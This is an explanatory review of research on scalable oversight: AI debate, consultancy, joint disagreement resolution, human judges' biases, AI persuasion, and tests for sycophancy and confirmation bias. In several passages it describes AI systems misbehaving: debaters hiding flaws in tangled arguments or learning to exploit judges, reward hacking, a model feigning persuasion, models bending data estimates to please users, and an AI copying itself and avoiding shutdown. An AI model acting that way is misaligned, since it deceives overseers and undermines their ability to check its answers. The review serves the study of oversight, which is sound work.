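In March 2025, Klincewicz, Cheng and colleagues argued in *What makes a theory of consciousness unscientific?* that the theory's core claims are untestable even in principle. The theory's supporters replied that it explains consciousness in objective, testable terms. The *Nature* paper appeared the following month, but its results were about brain areas and couldn't settle whether the theory's core claims were testable. An agreement on tests also commits only the people who made it, and many of the theory's critics had no part in this one.

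The collaboration has continued. *An open multi-center MEG-EEG dataset for studying conscious visual perception* (2026) explains that the consortium designed two experiments with the theorists and has been releasing data for other researchers to use. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes plans to test the same theories in monkeys and mice. Animal studies could provide recordings from individual neurons, which the human data lacked. Koch and Tononi are among the protocol's authors, so they were still willing to take part after the 2025 results.

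Another collaboration on consciousness ran into a different difficulty. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness* (2025) explains that rival theories may be about such different things that no experiment is central to all of them. Researchers may then compromise on a test that concerns only a minor part of each theory. Some theorists also need extra assumptions to make any prediction, and they have so little confidence in it that they lose little if it fails.

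### What separates people who disagree about AI risk

Agreed tests are especially hard to find for questions about the distant future. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median expert on AI gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Months of discussion did little to narrow the gap between the two groups. Some readers suspected that the superforecasters hadn't properly understood the arguments for concern.

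The Forecasting Research Institute tested this in April and May 2023 with a smaller, more intensive project, which Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. They recruited 11 "sceptics", nine of whom were superforecasters, and 11 "concerned" people who worked on AI safety or knew a lot about AI. The participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an *existential catastrophe* by 2100, meaning either human extinction or a collapse so severe that the population or the world economy would stay tiny for at least a million years.

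Over eight weeks, the typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical concerned participant spent 31. They debated online, and every two weeks they had a video call with someone from the other group in which they tried to summarise each other's views. Moderators ran most of the calls.

| Group | Median before | Median after | Mean before | Mean after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |
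| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |

The gap between the medians shrank by about five percentage points, almost entirely because the concerned group became less worried. But the discussions may have contributed little to this change. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them said this was because governments and the public were taking AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4. The study had no comparison group that followed the same news without joining the debate.

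Misunderstanding doesn't seem to have been the main obstacle. In a survey at the end, each group listed the other side's best arguments, and the lists largely matched what the other side had written. They differed in places. For example, the sceptics left out one concerned participant's argument that many things would have to go right for humanity to survive. Rosenberg and colleagues accept that summarising an argument may not require the deepest kind of understanding.

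The participants then looked for *cruxes*, which in this project were events observable by 2030 that would change their estimates of the long-term risk. They and the organisers came up with about 250 ideas and made quick forecasts on 33. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down.

Such a question could bring two people closer to agreement. Suppose a worried forecaster thinks this discovery is 60% likely by 2030, while a sceptic thinks it is 10% likely.

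| | Worried forecaster's risk estimate | Sceptic's risk estimate | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 20% | 1% | 19 |
| If testers make the discovery | 28% | 5.5% | 22.5 |
| If they don't | 8% | 0.5% | 7.5 |

Both people are coherent, because each one's current estimate is the average of their two possible future estimates, weighted by how likely they think each outcome is. The average is 0.6 × 28% + 0.4 × 8% = 20% for the worried forecaster and 0.1 × 5.5% + 0.9 × 0.5% = 1% for the sceptic.

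The worried forecaster expects a gap of 0.6 × 22.5 + 0.4 × 7.5 = 16.5 points on average, and the sceptic expects 0.1 × 22.5 + 0.9 × 7.5 = 9 points. Both expect the gap to shrink because each thinks the evidence will probably move the other. If they had agreed on how likely the discovery was, the expected gap would have stayed at 19 points, unless one outcome could make the sceptic the more worried of the two.

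The real cruxes would narrow the gap much less. For a typical pair of participants, the METR question would reduce the expected gap by roughly 5%, from 22.7 points to about 21.5. The organisers didn't ask how people would respond to several surprises at once, so the effects of different cruxes can't be added up.

Part of the reason is that someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't coherently expect more than a 10% chance of later putting it above 1%, because a 10% chance of believing 1% already accounts for the whole 0.1%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* adds that people who disagree strongly probably won't find one question that greatly reduces the gap, since they would already disagree less if such a question existed.

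The project was more successful at showing where the two groups disagreed. Both gave a chance of around 90% that AI would outperform people in nearly all economically important kinds of thinking by 2100. But the concerned group's median estimate for when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The concerned group gave a 40% chance of some very bad outcome from AI within the next thousand years, including outcomes less severe than extinction, and the sceptics gave 30%. Much of the dispute was therefore about how soon such harm might happen and how severe it would be.

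The groups also trusted different kinds of evidence. Sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly and gave little weight to long theoretical arguments, but said that demonstrations of dangerous abilities would affect their views. Concerned participants were more willing to rely on theory. For both groups, one of the most informative cruxes was whether their own peers would change their minds. Relying on peers may be sensible if the people they trust would change their minds only in response to important new evidence, but it may also reflect social pressure.

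Most of the short-term questions will resolve by 2030, when researchers can check which group forecast them better. The results will provide some evidence about each group's accuracy, although being right about AI in 2030 doesn't guarantee being right about 2100.

### Why beliefs outlive the reasons for them

Kahneman wouldn't have been surprised that so few participants changed sides. He argues that people usually find the reasons for a belief convincing because they already hold it, even though they think they hold it because of the reasons. Refuting the reasons therefore leaves the belief in place. He thinks that in politics and religion, people mostly believe what those they love and trust believe.

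He cites experiments by the psychologist Lee Ross, in which people guessed which of several suicide notes were genuine and then heard how well they had done. Those who received good feedback rated themselves as more empathetic. Even after the experimenters told them the feedback had been a mix-up, these participants still believed they were unusually empathetic.

Kahneman noticed the same thing in himself. His 2011 book *Thinking, Fast and Slow* has a chapter on *behavioural priming*, the idea that small cues influence what people do without their knowing it. In one famous study, people made to think about old age walked more slowly. Other researchers later discredited much of this work, and he publicly retracted the chapter. Yet he couldn't think of any important opinion he had changed as a result.

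His claim that people don't change their minds about anything important is too strong to take literally, and he calls it only a first approximation. Some researchers surveyed by Isch and colleagues did revise narrower beliefs. One team, for example, found that its own choice of analysis had partly caused a dramatic conflict with an earlier theory.

Opponents can also agree on narrower claims without giving up their general outlook. Kahneman spent six or seven years working with Gary Klein, a psychologist who admired the expert intuition that Kahneman distrusted. They eventually agreed on three conditions under which people should trust an expert's intuition. Klein remained an admirer and Kahneman a critic, but readers can use the conditions to judge whether to trust a particular expert without deciding whose attitude was better.

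The people watching the dispute may benefit most. Kahneman borrows a distinction from the philosopher Imre Lakatos between theorists who respond to surprises by improving a theory and those who only defend it. He thinks the difference eventually becomes obvious to everyone, except perhaps the theorist. The leading supporters of behavioural priming never accepted that they were wrong, but graduate students learned not to stake their careers on it.

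An adversarial collaboration therefore helps someone overseeing an AI's answer to a contested question mostly by producing fairer tests, narrower claims and a clear account of where the two sides disagree. Neither side may ever concede. The same is true of a debate between two AI systems, where the judge has to decide even if neither system gives way. If the overseer and the people who disagree about an answer settle in advance what evidence would count against it, they will at least have a record to consult when someone finds a clever reason to dismiss that evidence.

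## Debate between AI systems before judges with prior beliefs

In a *debate*, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge decides between them. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed the procedure in 2018 so that people could supervise systems more capable than themselves. Each system tries to expose the flaws in the other's answer, so the judge doesn't have to find them alone. But on a contested question the judge usually has an opinion already, and may side with whichever system argues for it.

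### How the procedures work

A typical debate has four steps:

1. The organisers give each system, usually a copy of the same model, one of two answers to defend.
2. Each system writes an opening argument, often with quotations or sources.
3. Over two or three rounds, each system replies to the other. In some versions the judge can ask questions.
4. The judge picks an answer and says how confident they are.

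If developers use debates for training, they reward the system that wins. Over many debates, both sides learn to argue in whatever way persuades the judge.

Researchers usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single AI argues for an assigned answer. The judge can question the AI but hears from no opponent, and the assigned answer is wrong half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that everyday use of AI has much the same structure, since one person decides whether to accept one model's answer. In everyday use, though, the model picks its own answer, a version researchers call *open consultancy*, and it may be right far more than half the time.

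The argument for debate is that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Suppose an AI falsely claims that a medicine is safe during pregnancy and cites ten trials. It has to keep its whole story consistent under attack, while its opponent only has to find one decisive flaw, such as that all ten trials excluded pregnant women. The judge can understand that point without knowing any pharmacology. If true answers therefore tend to win, training on the verdicts will reward honesty.

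Debate works only if the opponent can find the flaw in a bad argument and the judge can recognise it. A dishonest debater might build an argument so long and tangled that nobody can find the mistake, which researchers call the *obfuscated arguments problem*. Judges may also favour the more persuasive side even when it is wrong. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people judge AI debates about detective stories. Devices such as jargon and extra length moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was right.

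Early tests often used weaker AI models as judges instead of people. The broadest, *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024), used nine sets of questions, including mathematics, science and reading comprehension. Debate led to more accurate verdicts than consultancy on all nine. Debate also clearly improved on the judge's unaided answers when the debaters could read an article that the judge couldn't see, but otherwise it helped a little or not at all.

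Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that consultancy is easy to outperform, because half the consultants argue for a wrong answer. When they also let the AI choose its own answer, a lone consultant was equally convincing whether its choice was right or wrong. Adding an opponent made judges much better at rejecting wrong choices and slightly worse at accepting right ones.

### Judges with opposite views of COVID-19

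Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, chose human judges for their opposing views on COVID-19. From 650 survey respondents, they selected 34 with mainstream scientific views and 34 sceptics, who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks didn't work.

The judges assessed 121 claims that experts had checked against scientific articles, such as the claim that cloth masks block fewer droplets than surgical ones. For each claim, a judge said whether it was true and how confident they were, went through three rounds with either two AI debaters or one AI consultant, and then answered again. OpenAI's GPT-4o played all the AI roles. It could cite both reliable and misleading sources, which the judges couldn't look up. After removing incomplete or rushed sessions, the researchers had 448 sessions with debaters and 448 with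 a consultant.

| Judges | Accuracy with debate | Accuracy with consultancy | Difference in final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% | 10.1 points |
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% | 15.2 points |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% | 4.7 points |

The difference among sceptics wasn't statistically significant, and 2.7 of its 4.7 points existed before the AI said anything. Sceptics improved with debate about as much as mainstream judges did. But they started out almost as accurate, so their general views on COVID-19 hadn't misled them much on these claims. The experiment is therefore a weaker test of whether debate can overcome a mistaken prior belief than the choice of judges suggests.

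The changes in individual verdicts show where the 15.2 points came from. Rahman and colleagues report the first two rows of the table below for mainstream judges, and the other two can be calculated from the accuracy figures.

| Mainstream judges' verdicts | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Right before and after | 55.6% | 40.5% |
| Right before, wrong after | 8.6% | 22.9% |
| Wrong before, right after | 15.5% | 15.4% |
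| Wrong before and after | 20.3% | 21.2% |

Debate corrected judges' wrong answers no more often than consultancy did. Almost all of its advantage came from judges who started with the right answer and kept it. Judges who began with a strong but mistaken opinion corrected it somewhat more often with a consultant (42% of the time) than with a debate (33%), though that difference could easily be chance.

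Consultancy hurt accuracy so much because half the consultants were defending false answers. Mainstream judges who started with the right answer kept it only 39.5% of the time when the consultant argued against it. Across all judges, about 84% of final verdicts were right when the consultant defended the truth and about 37% when it didn't. If those rates held, a consultant that was right 70% of the time would produce the same accuracy as debate, and one that was right 90% of the time would produce about 79%.

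An overseer who knows that an AI is right 90% of the time on similar questions might do better with a consultant than with a debate, or better still by accepting the AI's answers outright. On a contested question, the overseer has no such figure, and debate limits the harm if the AI turns out to be unreliable.

Debate also improved calibration. The judges' Brier score, where lower is better, fell from 0.272 to 0.231 with debate and rose from 0.266 to 0.335 with consultancy. These numbers fit the 0-to-1 form of the score, in which always answering 50% gives 0.25. On the 0-to-2 form, someone who is right 70.1% of the time and always states the same confidence would score at least 0.42, so 0.231 would be implausibly low, especially since these judges were overconfident.

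Debate thus took the judges from scoring slightly worse than they would have by always answering 50% to scoring slightly better, while consultancy left them much worse. Even after a debate, they would have scored better, at 0.21, by stating 70% confidence in every verdict. Their score of 0.231 is what someone would get who was right 70% of the time but always claimed to be about 85% sure.

The comparison between the procedures has a serious weakness, because all 68 judges did the consultancy sessions first. The researchers then picked 51 of them for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate judges were therefore more practised and probably more careful. They weren't much more accurate than the full group before the sessions started, which suggests they knew little more about the claims, but they could still have learned more from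 the arguments by reading carefully. The study also used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and newer models may be better at defending both true and false answers.

A newer experiment used each judge for only one session. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, recruited 507 people to judge claims about ten little-known scientific and technological developments. About half began with a true general belief about the topic and half with a false one. The debaters and consultants were copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate, a statistically significant gain, and went from 51.3% to 48.8% with consultancy.

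Part of that gain may have come from judges merely doubting their first answers. There were two options, so judges who dropped their opinion and guessed at random would also have risen from 41% to about 50% accuracy. With around a hundred people in each group, a final accuracy of 57.6% isn't clearly better than guessing or consultancy. The evidence for debate looks stronger when Carro and colleagues add the people who read a debate before discussing it with others. In that larger group, 61.3% of verdicts after the debate were right.

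Confident judges were also right more often, although not as often as they thought. Those who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 were right 75% of the time. AI judges benefited less consistently from the debates. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that was not quite statistically significant.

### When the overseer already knows the AI's answer

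The judges in these debates didn't know which answer the AI would have given if asked directly. Real overseers often know, because that answer is what they are checking. If they think the AI is usually right, they have a reason to favour that answer before the debate begins.

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied overseers in this position. Participants answered difficult questions about law, medicine and the invented language Lojban with help from older OpenAI models. They knew that the AI was usually but not always right. It was right on three out of four questions.

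In the first experiment, 192 people guessed the answers to four questions, questioned the AI as much as they liked, and answered again. Before questioning it, half of them also read two short AI-written arguments, one for each possible answer. This resembles a one-round debate and uses a standard remedy for confirmation bias, making people consider the opposite view.

Final accuracy was 73% for people who read both arguments and 69% for those who didn't. The researchers found no significant overall benefit from the arguments. Participants were right 71% of the time on average, and they would have done better by accepting every answer the AI gave.

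The arguments did make people less deferential to the AI. Someone who started at 50% and made the average shift would have ended up 83% confident in the AI's answer without the arguments, and 74% confident with them. In an analysis the researchers hadn't planned in advance, people who read both arguments were also more accurate on the questions the AI got wrong.

But reading both arguments made calibration worse. The Brier score was 0.376 with the arguments and 0.329 without them. Recchia and colleagues may have used a different form of the score from Rahman and colleagues, so the scores are comparable only between the two groups in this experiment. Calibration probably worsened because the AI was right 75% of the time, so high confidence in its answers was usually justified. Greater caution might have improved calibration with a less reliable AI.

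The second experiment gave people more time and outside sources. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers worked through 48 questions each. They saw the AI's answer, spent about 20 minutes researching it online, and gave a final probability. Half of them also had a list of AI-written suggestions about what to look up. The list made no significant difference to accuracy, which was 73% with it and 74% without. Experts thought only about 40% of the suggestions were likely to help.

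After doing their research, participants in both groups were more confident in the AI's answer than before, including when it was wrong. This happened even among people who earned a $15 bonus for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues think participants treated support for any part of the AI's answer as support for its conclusion. This mistake is easy to make because a wrong answer can contain many true statements.

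The experiment can't establish that seeing the AI's answer caused the problem, though, because questions that mislead an AI may also mislead people who search on their own. Ten other people worked without AI help and were right 73% of the time, about the same as everyone else. Two of them beat all 106 participants who had seen the AI's answers, and two did very badly, so the group is too small and varied to settle the matter.

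Recchia and colleagues also re-examined data from 2022 in which people working with an AI did better than either the people or the AI alone. They suspect that people gave their own answer when they knew it and accepted the AI's when they didn't. Using an AI this way is sensible, but it doesn't check the AI's answers, and it stops helping once the AI knows everything the person knows. In the version of their paper published in 2026, they caution that their experiments provide little evidence about oversight methods more elaborate than the simple ones they tested.

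### Asking the systems to settle their disagreement

A debater has to defend its assigned answer even if the opponent's argument is better. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, removed that requirement. Their procedure is closer to adversarial collaboration between scientists, since both models are supposed to look for the truth and work out exactly where they disagree:

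1. Two different models answer a question independently. If they disagree, each explains its answer.
2. Each reads the other's explanation and identifies the *crux*, the premise or step responsible for the disagreement.
3. Each decides whether to keep its answer or adopt the other's, and writes a new explanation.
4. They repeat this until they agree or have taken five turns.
5. A judge reads the exchange and gives a final answer.

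The researchers tested this on 620 very difficult multiple-choice questions that exactly one of the two models had initially answered correctly. The judges were small AI models. In the debate condition, the models had to keep defending their original answers. In *double consultancy*, each explained its answer without seeing the other's explanation.

| Accuracy of | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 | Average |
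|---|---|---|---|
| Judge without help | 19.2% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| Judge after debate | 52.2% | 46.3% | 49.2% |
| Judge after double consultancy | 59.3% | 54.6% | 57.0% |
| Judge after joint resolution | 56.5% | 67.6% | 62.1% |
| Stronger of the two models alone | 64.4% | 64.9% | 64.6% |

On each question, exactly one of the two models started with the right answer, so choosing between them at random would have scored 50%. These judges did no better than that after a debate. Joint resolution beat debate by 12.9 points on average and double consultancy by 5.1, but for GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, double consultancy did better than joint resolution. Someone who knew which model was stronger could have beaten all three procedures on average by always trusting it.

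In joint resolution, the models agreed on 607 of the 620 questions, and the judges accepted the agreed answer in all but two of those cases. The judges therefore had almost no effect on accuracy, which depended on which model gave way. On the hardest set of questions, judges were about 38% accurate after joint resolution between GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, compared with about 57% after double consultancy. The model with the right answer must have given it up more often than it persuaded the other model.

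Jiang and colleagues call it an "agreement trap" when both models settle on a wrong answer. An overseer who sees only the agreed answer misses the original disagreement, which would have shown that the question needed attention. It would be safer to keep both original answers and ask the model that changed its answer which argument led to the change. The overseer could then check that argument instead of treating the agreement as a check.

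Joint resolution also helped most when the judge was weak. With stronger AI judges, debate did about three points better. The method assumes that both models follow instructions and reason in good faith. An AI trying to get the overseer to accept a false answer could pretend to be persuaded or refuse to concede. Jiang and colleagues didn't test such a model, but they think debate would be similarly vulnerable to one.

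### Arguments built from many judgments

Debate was meant for cases when models can't be trusted, and theorists have been looking for rules under which a dishonest debater would lose even with a complicated argument. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) addresses tasks that depend partly on human judgment, such as a research project in the social sciences.

In the paper's example, an AI called Alice claims that a statistical assumption is justified. Everyone has agreed to accept the claim if most of the published papers on the subject are correct and support it. There are 99 papers, far too many for the judge to assess. A second AI, Bob, tries to show that Alice is wrong.

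Suppose Alice says that 66 of the 99 papers support her. If her claim is false, no more than 49 really do, so she must be wrong about at least 17 of the 66. If Bob picks one of the 66 at random, he has at least a one-in-four chance of finding a mistake. After ten independent picks, the chance that he has found at least one is about 94%. The judge only has to assess the papers Bob picks.

Now suppose Alice says that exactly 50 papers support her. One mistake would overturn her majority, but a random pick would have only a one-in-fifty chance of finding it, so Bob might have to check all 50. The new rules let him object instead that the argument is too sensitive to small errors. If he's right, Alice loses. Analysis of competing hypotheses also includes a check for this weakness, but analysts can still report a conclusion that has it.

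Li and colleagues measure this sensitivity with a number, ρ, which is 4 in the first case. Bob's chance of finding a mistake in one step is at least 1/ρ. If the judge still can't assess the paper he picks, Alice breaks her claim about that paper into smaller claims, and Bob picks again. After d steps, his chance of having followed a mistake all the way down is at least

(1/ρ)ᵈ

With ρ = 4 and three steps, that probability is 1 in 64. Repeating the procedure 300 times would expose a false claim with about 99% probability, whereas fully checking a three-step argument with 99 parts at each step would mean checking nearly a million small claims.

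The theorem shows that honesty is each debater's best strategy, whatever the other one does. Alice wins if her claim is true and she can support it with a sturdy enough argument, but if it's false, Bob can almost certainly expose it. Li and colleagues also prove that no other procedure can do fundamentally better if it can use human judgments only by asking for them one at a time.

However, the result requires everyone to accept the rule for combining the smaller claims. This leaves out the main difficulty with contested questions, because people who disagree about a question often disagree about that rule too. Many would deny, for example, that a majority of published papers settles a question. Some true claims may also have no sturdy argument, and an honest Alice would lose when defending them.

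The theorem also assumes that the judge's verdicts on the smallest claims are correct. If the judge dismisses every paper that supports an unwelcome conclusion, the final verdict will reflect that bias. Breaking up the argument could still help, since people may find it easier to be fair about one paper than about a whole political dispute, but the theorem can't establish that.

### Persuasive systems and human judges

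All of these procedures rely on people reading what an AI has written without being misled by it. The evidence that people can do this is discouraging. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in four experiments involving 6,923 people. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a person, and then rated their agreement again.

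AI moved people about 14 points further than a chat about something unrelated did. Elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, moved people 8.3 points, even though the debaters had chosen the topics and prepared in advance. After coaching with the AI that had beaten them, the debaters moved people 9.7 points.

The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much it could write. It averaged 294 words per message and replied in less than a second. When the researchers limited it to the length and speed of the human debaters' messages, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12.

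Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with changes in opinion. People were barely more likely to think their partner had lied or made things up when more of the partner's claims were false (a correlation of 0.05). Most of the effect wore off within five to ten months, but that would be little help to an overseer who had already approved an AI system for release.

Nobody argued against the AI in these conversations, so they are better evidence about consultancy than about debate. They strengthen the case against letting one system argue unopposed, which is also the setup where Rahman and colleagues found the most harm. In a debate between copies of the same model, both sides are equally skilled and can write equally fast, so much of the advantage should cancel out.

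Adding an opposing debater doesn't make the judge better at recognising false claims. If one debater calls a statistic invented and the other insists that it's real, the judge may have no way to tell who is right and may fall back on prior belief. Kenton and colleagues partly addressed this problem in their reading tasks by giving judges a tool that checked whether a quotation appeared in the article. Overseers of contested questions could have someone check quotations and figures in the same way, even when nobody can check the conclusion.

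Training debaters could help or make things worse. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) found that models trained through debate were less prone to *reward hacking* (getting high scores by exploiting flaws in the scoring) than models trained on ordinary feedback from an AI judge. But Carro and colleagues cite another 2026 experiment in which debate training made answers to mathematics problems more accurate while also teaching the debaters to exploit the judge. Researchers could detect this by comparing the judge's verdicts with the known answers. On a contested question, they could not tell a debater that had learned to exploit the judge's opinions from one that had learned to argue well.

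Some precautions are easy to take. Carro and colleagues limited each turn to 100 words, which prevents either side from giving the judge too many claims to assess. Overseers can also vary which side speaks first from judge to judge. In the detective-story debates, people were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second.

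## Consistency and agreement as evidence

Even without an answer key for a debate's verdict, an overseer can check whether a judge's answers are consistent with each other, whether they stay the same when nothing relevant has changed, and whether other judges agree. These checks are better at exposing unreliable judges than at identifying reliable ones, because a judge can be consistently wrong and several judges can make the same mistake.

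### Answers that should fit together

Suppose an AI forecaster gives a 60% chance that a government will call an early election, a 50% chance that it will win if it calls one, and a 40% chance that it will call one and win. The last number should be 60% × 50% = 30%. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) measures the size of such an inconsistency by the profit a rival could guarantee by betting against the forecaster. In this example, the rival states 62.8%, 55.5% and 34.8%, which are consistent. On a logarithmic scoring rule, which adds up the logarithms of the probabilities each gave to what happened, the rival beats the forecaster by about 0.011 whether the government wins, loses or never calls the election, so the guaranteed profit is about 0.011.

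Rewording a question gives another check. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, asked models about people's conduct using both "was the action wrong?" and "was the action acceptable?" A consistent model answers "yes" to exactly one of them. If it answers "yes" 70% of the time to one and 45% of the time to the other, the total is 115%, and the extra 15 points reflect a preference for the word "yes", not a moral view. The officials in Friedman's survey showed a similar tendency when they judged opposite versions of a statement. Huang and Zhang also found that pushback from a user shifted models towards "no" under both wordings. An overseer who used only one wording could mistake that shift for a change of opinion.

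### Answers under pressure

Developers train many models on human approval, and people often approve of being agreed with. The resulting tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear is called *sycophancy*. Researchers usually test for it by asking a model a question, having a user disagree with its answer without giving new evidence, and counting how often the model changes its answer.

Huang and Zhang did this with eleven models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, in about 760,000 trials. In the main experiment, the models judged whether the narrator of each of 240 short stories had done something wrong. The researchers compared each trial with an otherwise identical one in which the user didn't object, to subtract the changes that would have happened anyway. The figures below show how many more answers changed when the user objected, in percentage points.

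| Model | User states the opposite opinion | User mildly questions the answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 38.1 | 4.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25.5 | 4.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.1 | 21.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.9 | 15.2 |

The models' rankings on the two kinds of pressure were almost unrelated (an average correlation of −0.01). Someone who tested only one kind could easily choose the wrong model for a setting where users apply the other.

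An average over many stories also hides where the problem is worst. The researchers first asked each model about each story 21 times. When a user then stated the opposite opinion, the effect was about 40 points larger on stories where the model's answers had been clearly divided than on those where it had always given the same answer. Claude Sonnet 5's answers changed 92 points more often on its ten most divided stories and 25.5 points more often overall. Claude Opus 5 was an exception, and its answers didn't change even on stories where they had been divided. A model may answer consistently on a question that people disagree about, so an overseer should ask it the question many times before testing how it responds to pressure.

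A model's firmness isn't evidence that it has a good argument. Some models held their position better when the transcript included their reasons for it, but filler of the same length that claimed careful thought without giving any argument had much of the same effect.

Changing an answer can also be the right response. In Huang and Zhang's arithmetic tests, one model redid the calculation after an objection and corrected itself, while another gave up correct answers without showing any working. A count of changed answers does not distinguish these cases. On a moral question, nobody can check the result to tell whether a model corrected itself or merely gave in.

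An overseer can avoid part of this problem by separately testing how the model responds to evidence. *Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) defines a model as free of sycophancy only if its answers stay the same when a user claims authority and change when the evidence changes. A model that never changes its answers passes the first test but fails the second. The overseer could therefore object once without giving a reason and, in a separate conversation, supply a relevant document that the model hasn't seen.

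Short tests may miss models that give in slowly to objections. *SPINE* (2026) runs conversations of up to 25 turns and writes each challenge in response to the model's last reply, whereas most earlier tests used a single objection or a few scripted ones.

### Accuracy and stability in fourteen models

A user can pressure a model without disputing anything, just by mentioning the result they hope for. In *Intelligence Without Integrity* (February 2026), Allen and Peterson tested whether this affects how models analyse data. They invented five years of prices for 50 hospitals, 18 of which had been through a merger. Merging raised prices by 7% to 10% in three departments and had no effect in the other three, so the average increase by the end was about 4.2%.

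Fourteen models analysed the data by writing and running their own code. Some requests were neutral ("I want to determine whether hospitals raise prices post merger"). Others began "I want to show that hospitals raise prices" or "I want to show that hospitals did not raise prices". The data and the question stayed the same. The experiment produced 2,160 responses, including those from a second version that relabelled the hospitals as shops.

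The models that estimated the effects most accurately after a neutral request also tended to change their estimates most when the user wanted to show no effect. Estimates from Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4 all fell sharply. Allen and Peterson suggest that a more capable model may find more defensible ways to analyse the data and may also be better at inferring what the user wants to hear, but they don't test this explanation directly.

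Their results are good evidence that accurate models can be unstable, but weaker evidence that accuracy and stability trade off, because part of the pattern may come from how the researchers measured stability. They divided the change in each estimate by the model's original estimate. In the three departments with no effect, an accurate model should start close to zero, so a fall from 0.2% to nothing would count as a 100% change. A poor model that started at 16% and fell to 13% would count as changing by only 19%, although its estimate moved fifteen times as far. The researchers also scored the overall quality of each analysis from 0 to 9. These scores also fell most for the leading models, but those models had more points to lose.

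Someone could also object that "I want to show" is a request to argue a case, and that a helpful assistant should argue it. Allen and Peterson answer that the model could change its presentation without changing its estimates. That is a reasonable standard for an analyst, and an overseer who wants to hold a model to it should first make the request in neutral wording, then repeat it with each possible preference.

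The comparison covers fourteen models from four companies, so it can't establish a general law. Claude Opus 5, which is newer and more capable than any of them, didn't yield to pressure in Huang and Zhang's experiment, although the pressure was of a different kind.

### Predictable changes of mind

Besides pressure tests, which check for changes in judgment that shouldn't happen, another test checks for a pattern across changes that might each be reasonable. It relies on the rule from the example of the worried forecaster and the sceptic, that a rational judge's expected future belief equals its present belief.

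Suppose a judge thinks an AI's answer is 60% likely to be right and is about to consult an expert. The expert endorses 80% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones.

- The chance of an endorsement is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 60%. The judge's belief would then rise to 0.48 / 0.60 = 80%.
- The chance of no endorsement is 40%. The judge's belief would then fall to 0.12 / 0.40 = 30%.
- The average of the two future beliefs is 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 30% = 60%, the same as now.

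The judge expects to learn something but can't expect its probability estimate to rise or fall on average. A judge who expected to end up at 70% on average would already have reason to say 70%. Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a *martingale*.

*Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) used the rule to test six models from 2024 and 2025 for confirmation bias. The models reasoned step by step about forecasting questions, opinions from an online debating forum, and whether a conference should accept a scientific paper. GPT-4o read the reasoning and estimated how strongly each model believed the claim at each stage. The researchers then fitted a line to predict the change in belief from the starting belief. A slope of zero fits the rule. A slope of 0.10 means a belief starting at 80% tends to move 6 percentage points further upwards than one starting at 20%, so views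 become more extreme.

The slope was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, instructions and subject. It averaged 0.037 for forecasts, 0.086 for papers and 0.103 for opinions, so the drift was greatest where there was no answer key. These figures are for a single step of reasoning, and the drift could build up over many. Telling models to think critically reduced the drift on forecasts but not on the other subjects. When two copies of a model debated the forecasting questions instead, none of the 18 combinations had a statistically significant slope in either direction.

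On forecasts, combinations with more drift also had worse Brier scores. He et al. didn't establish the same link for papers, possibly because acceptance decisions are an unreliable answer key, and they couldn't test for it on opinions.

A positive slope reveals a mistake but not necessarily confirmation bias. Consider a judge who gives 60% to claims that are true 80% of the time, then thinks harder and moves to 80%. The change is predictable, but it makes the judge more accurate. The mistake was the first answer, which was too cautious, like those of the Canadian intelligence analysts. An overseer without an answer key can't distinguish this judge from one whose further thinking reinforces a prejudice.

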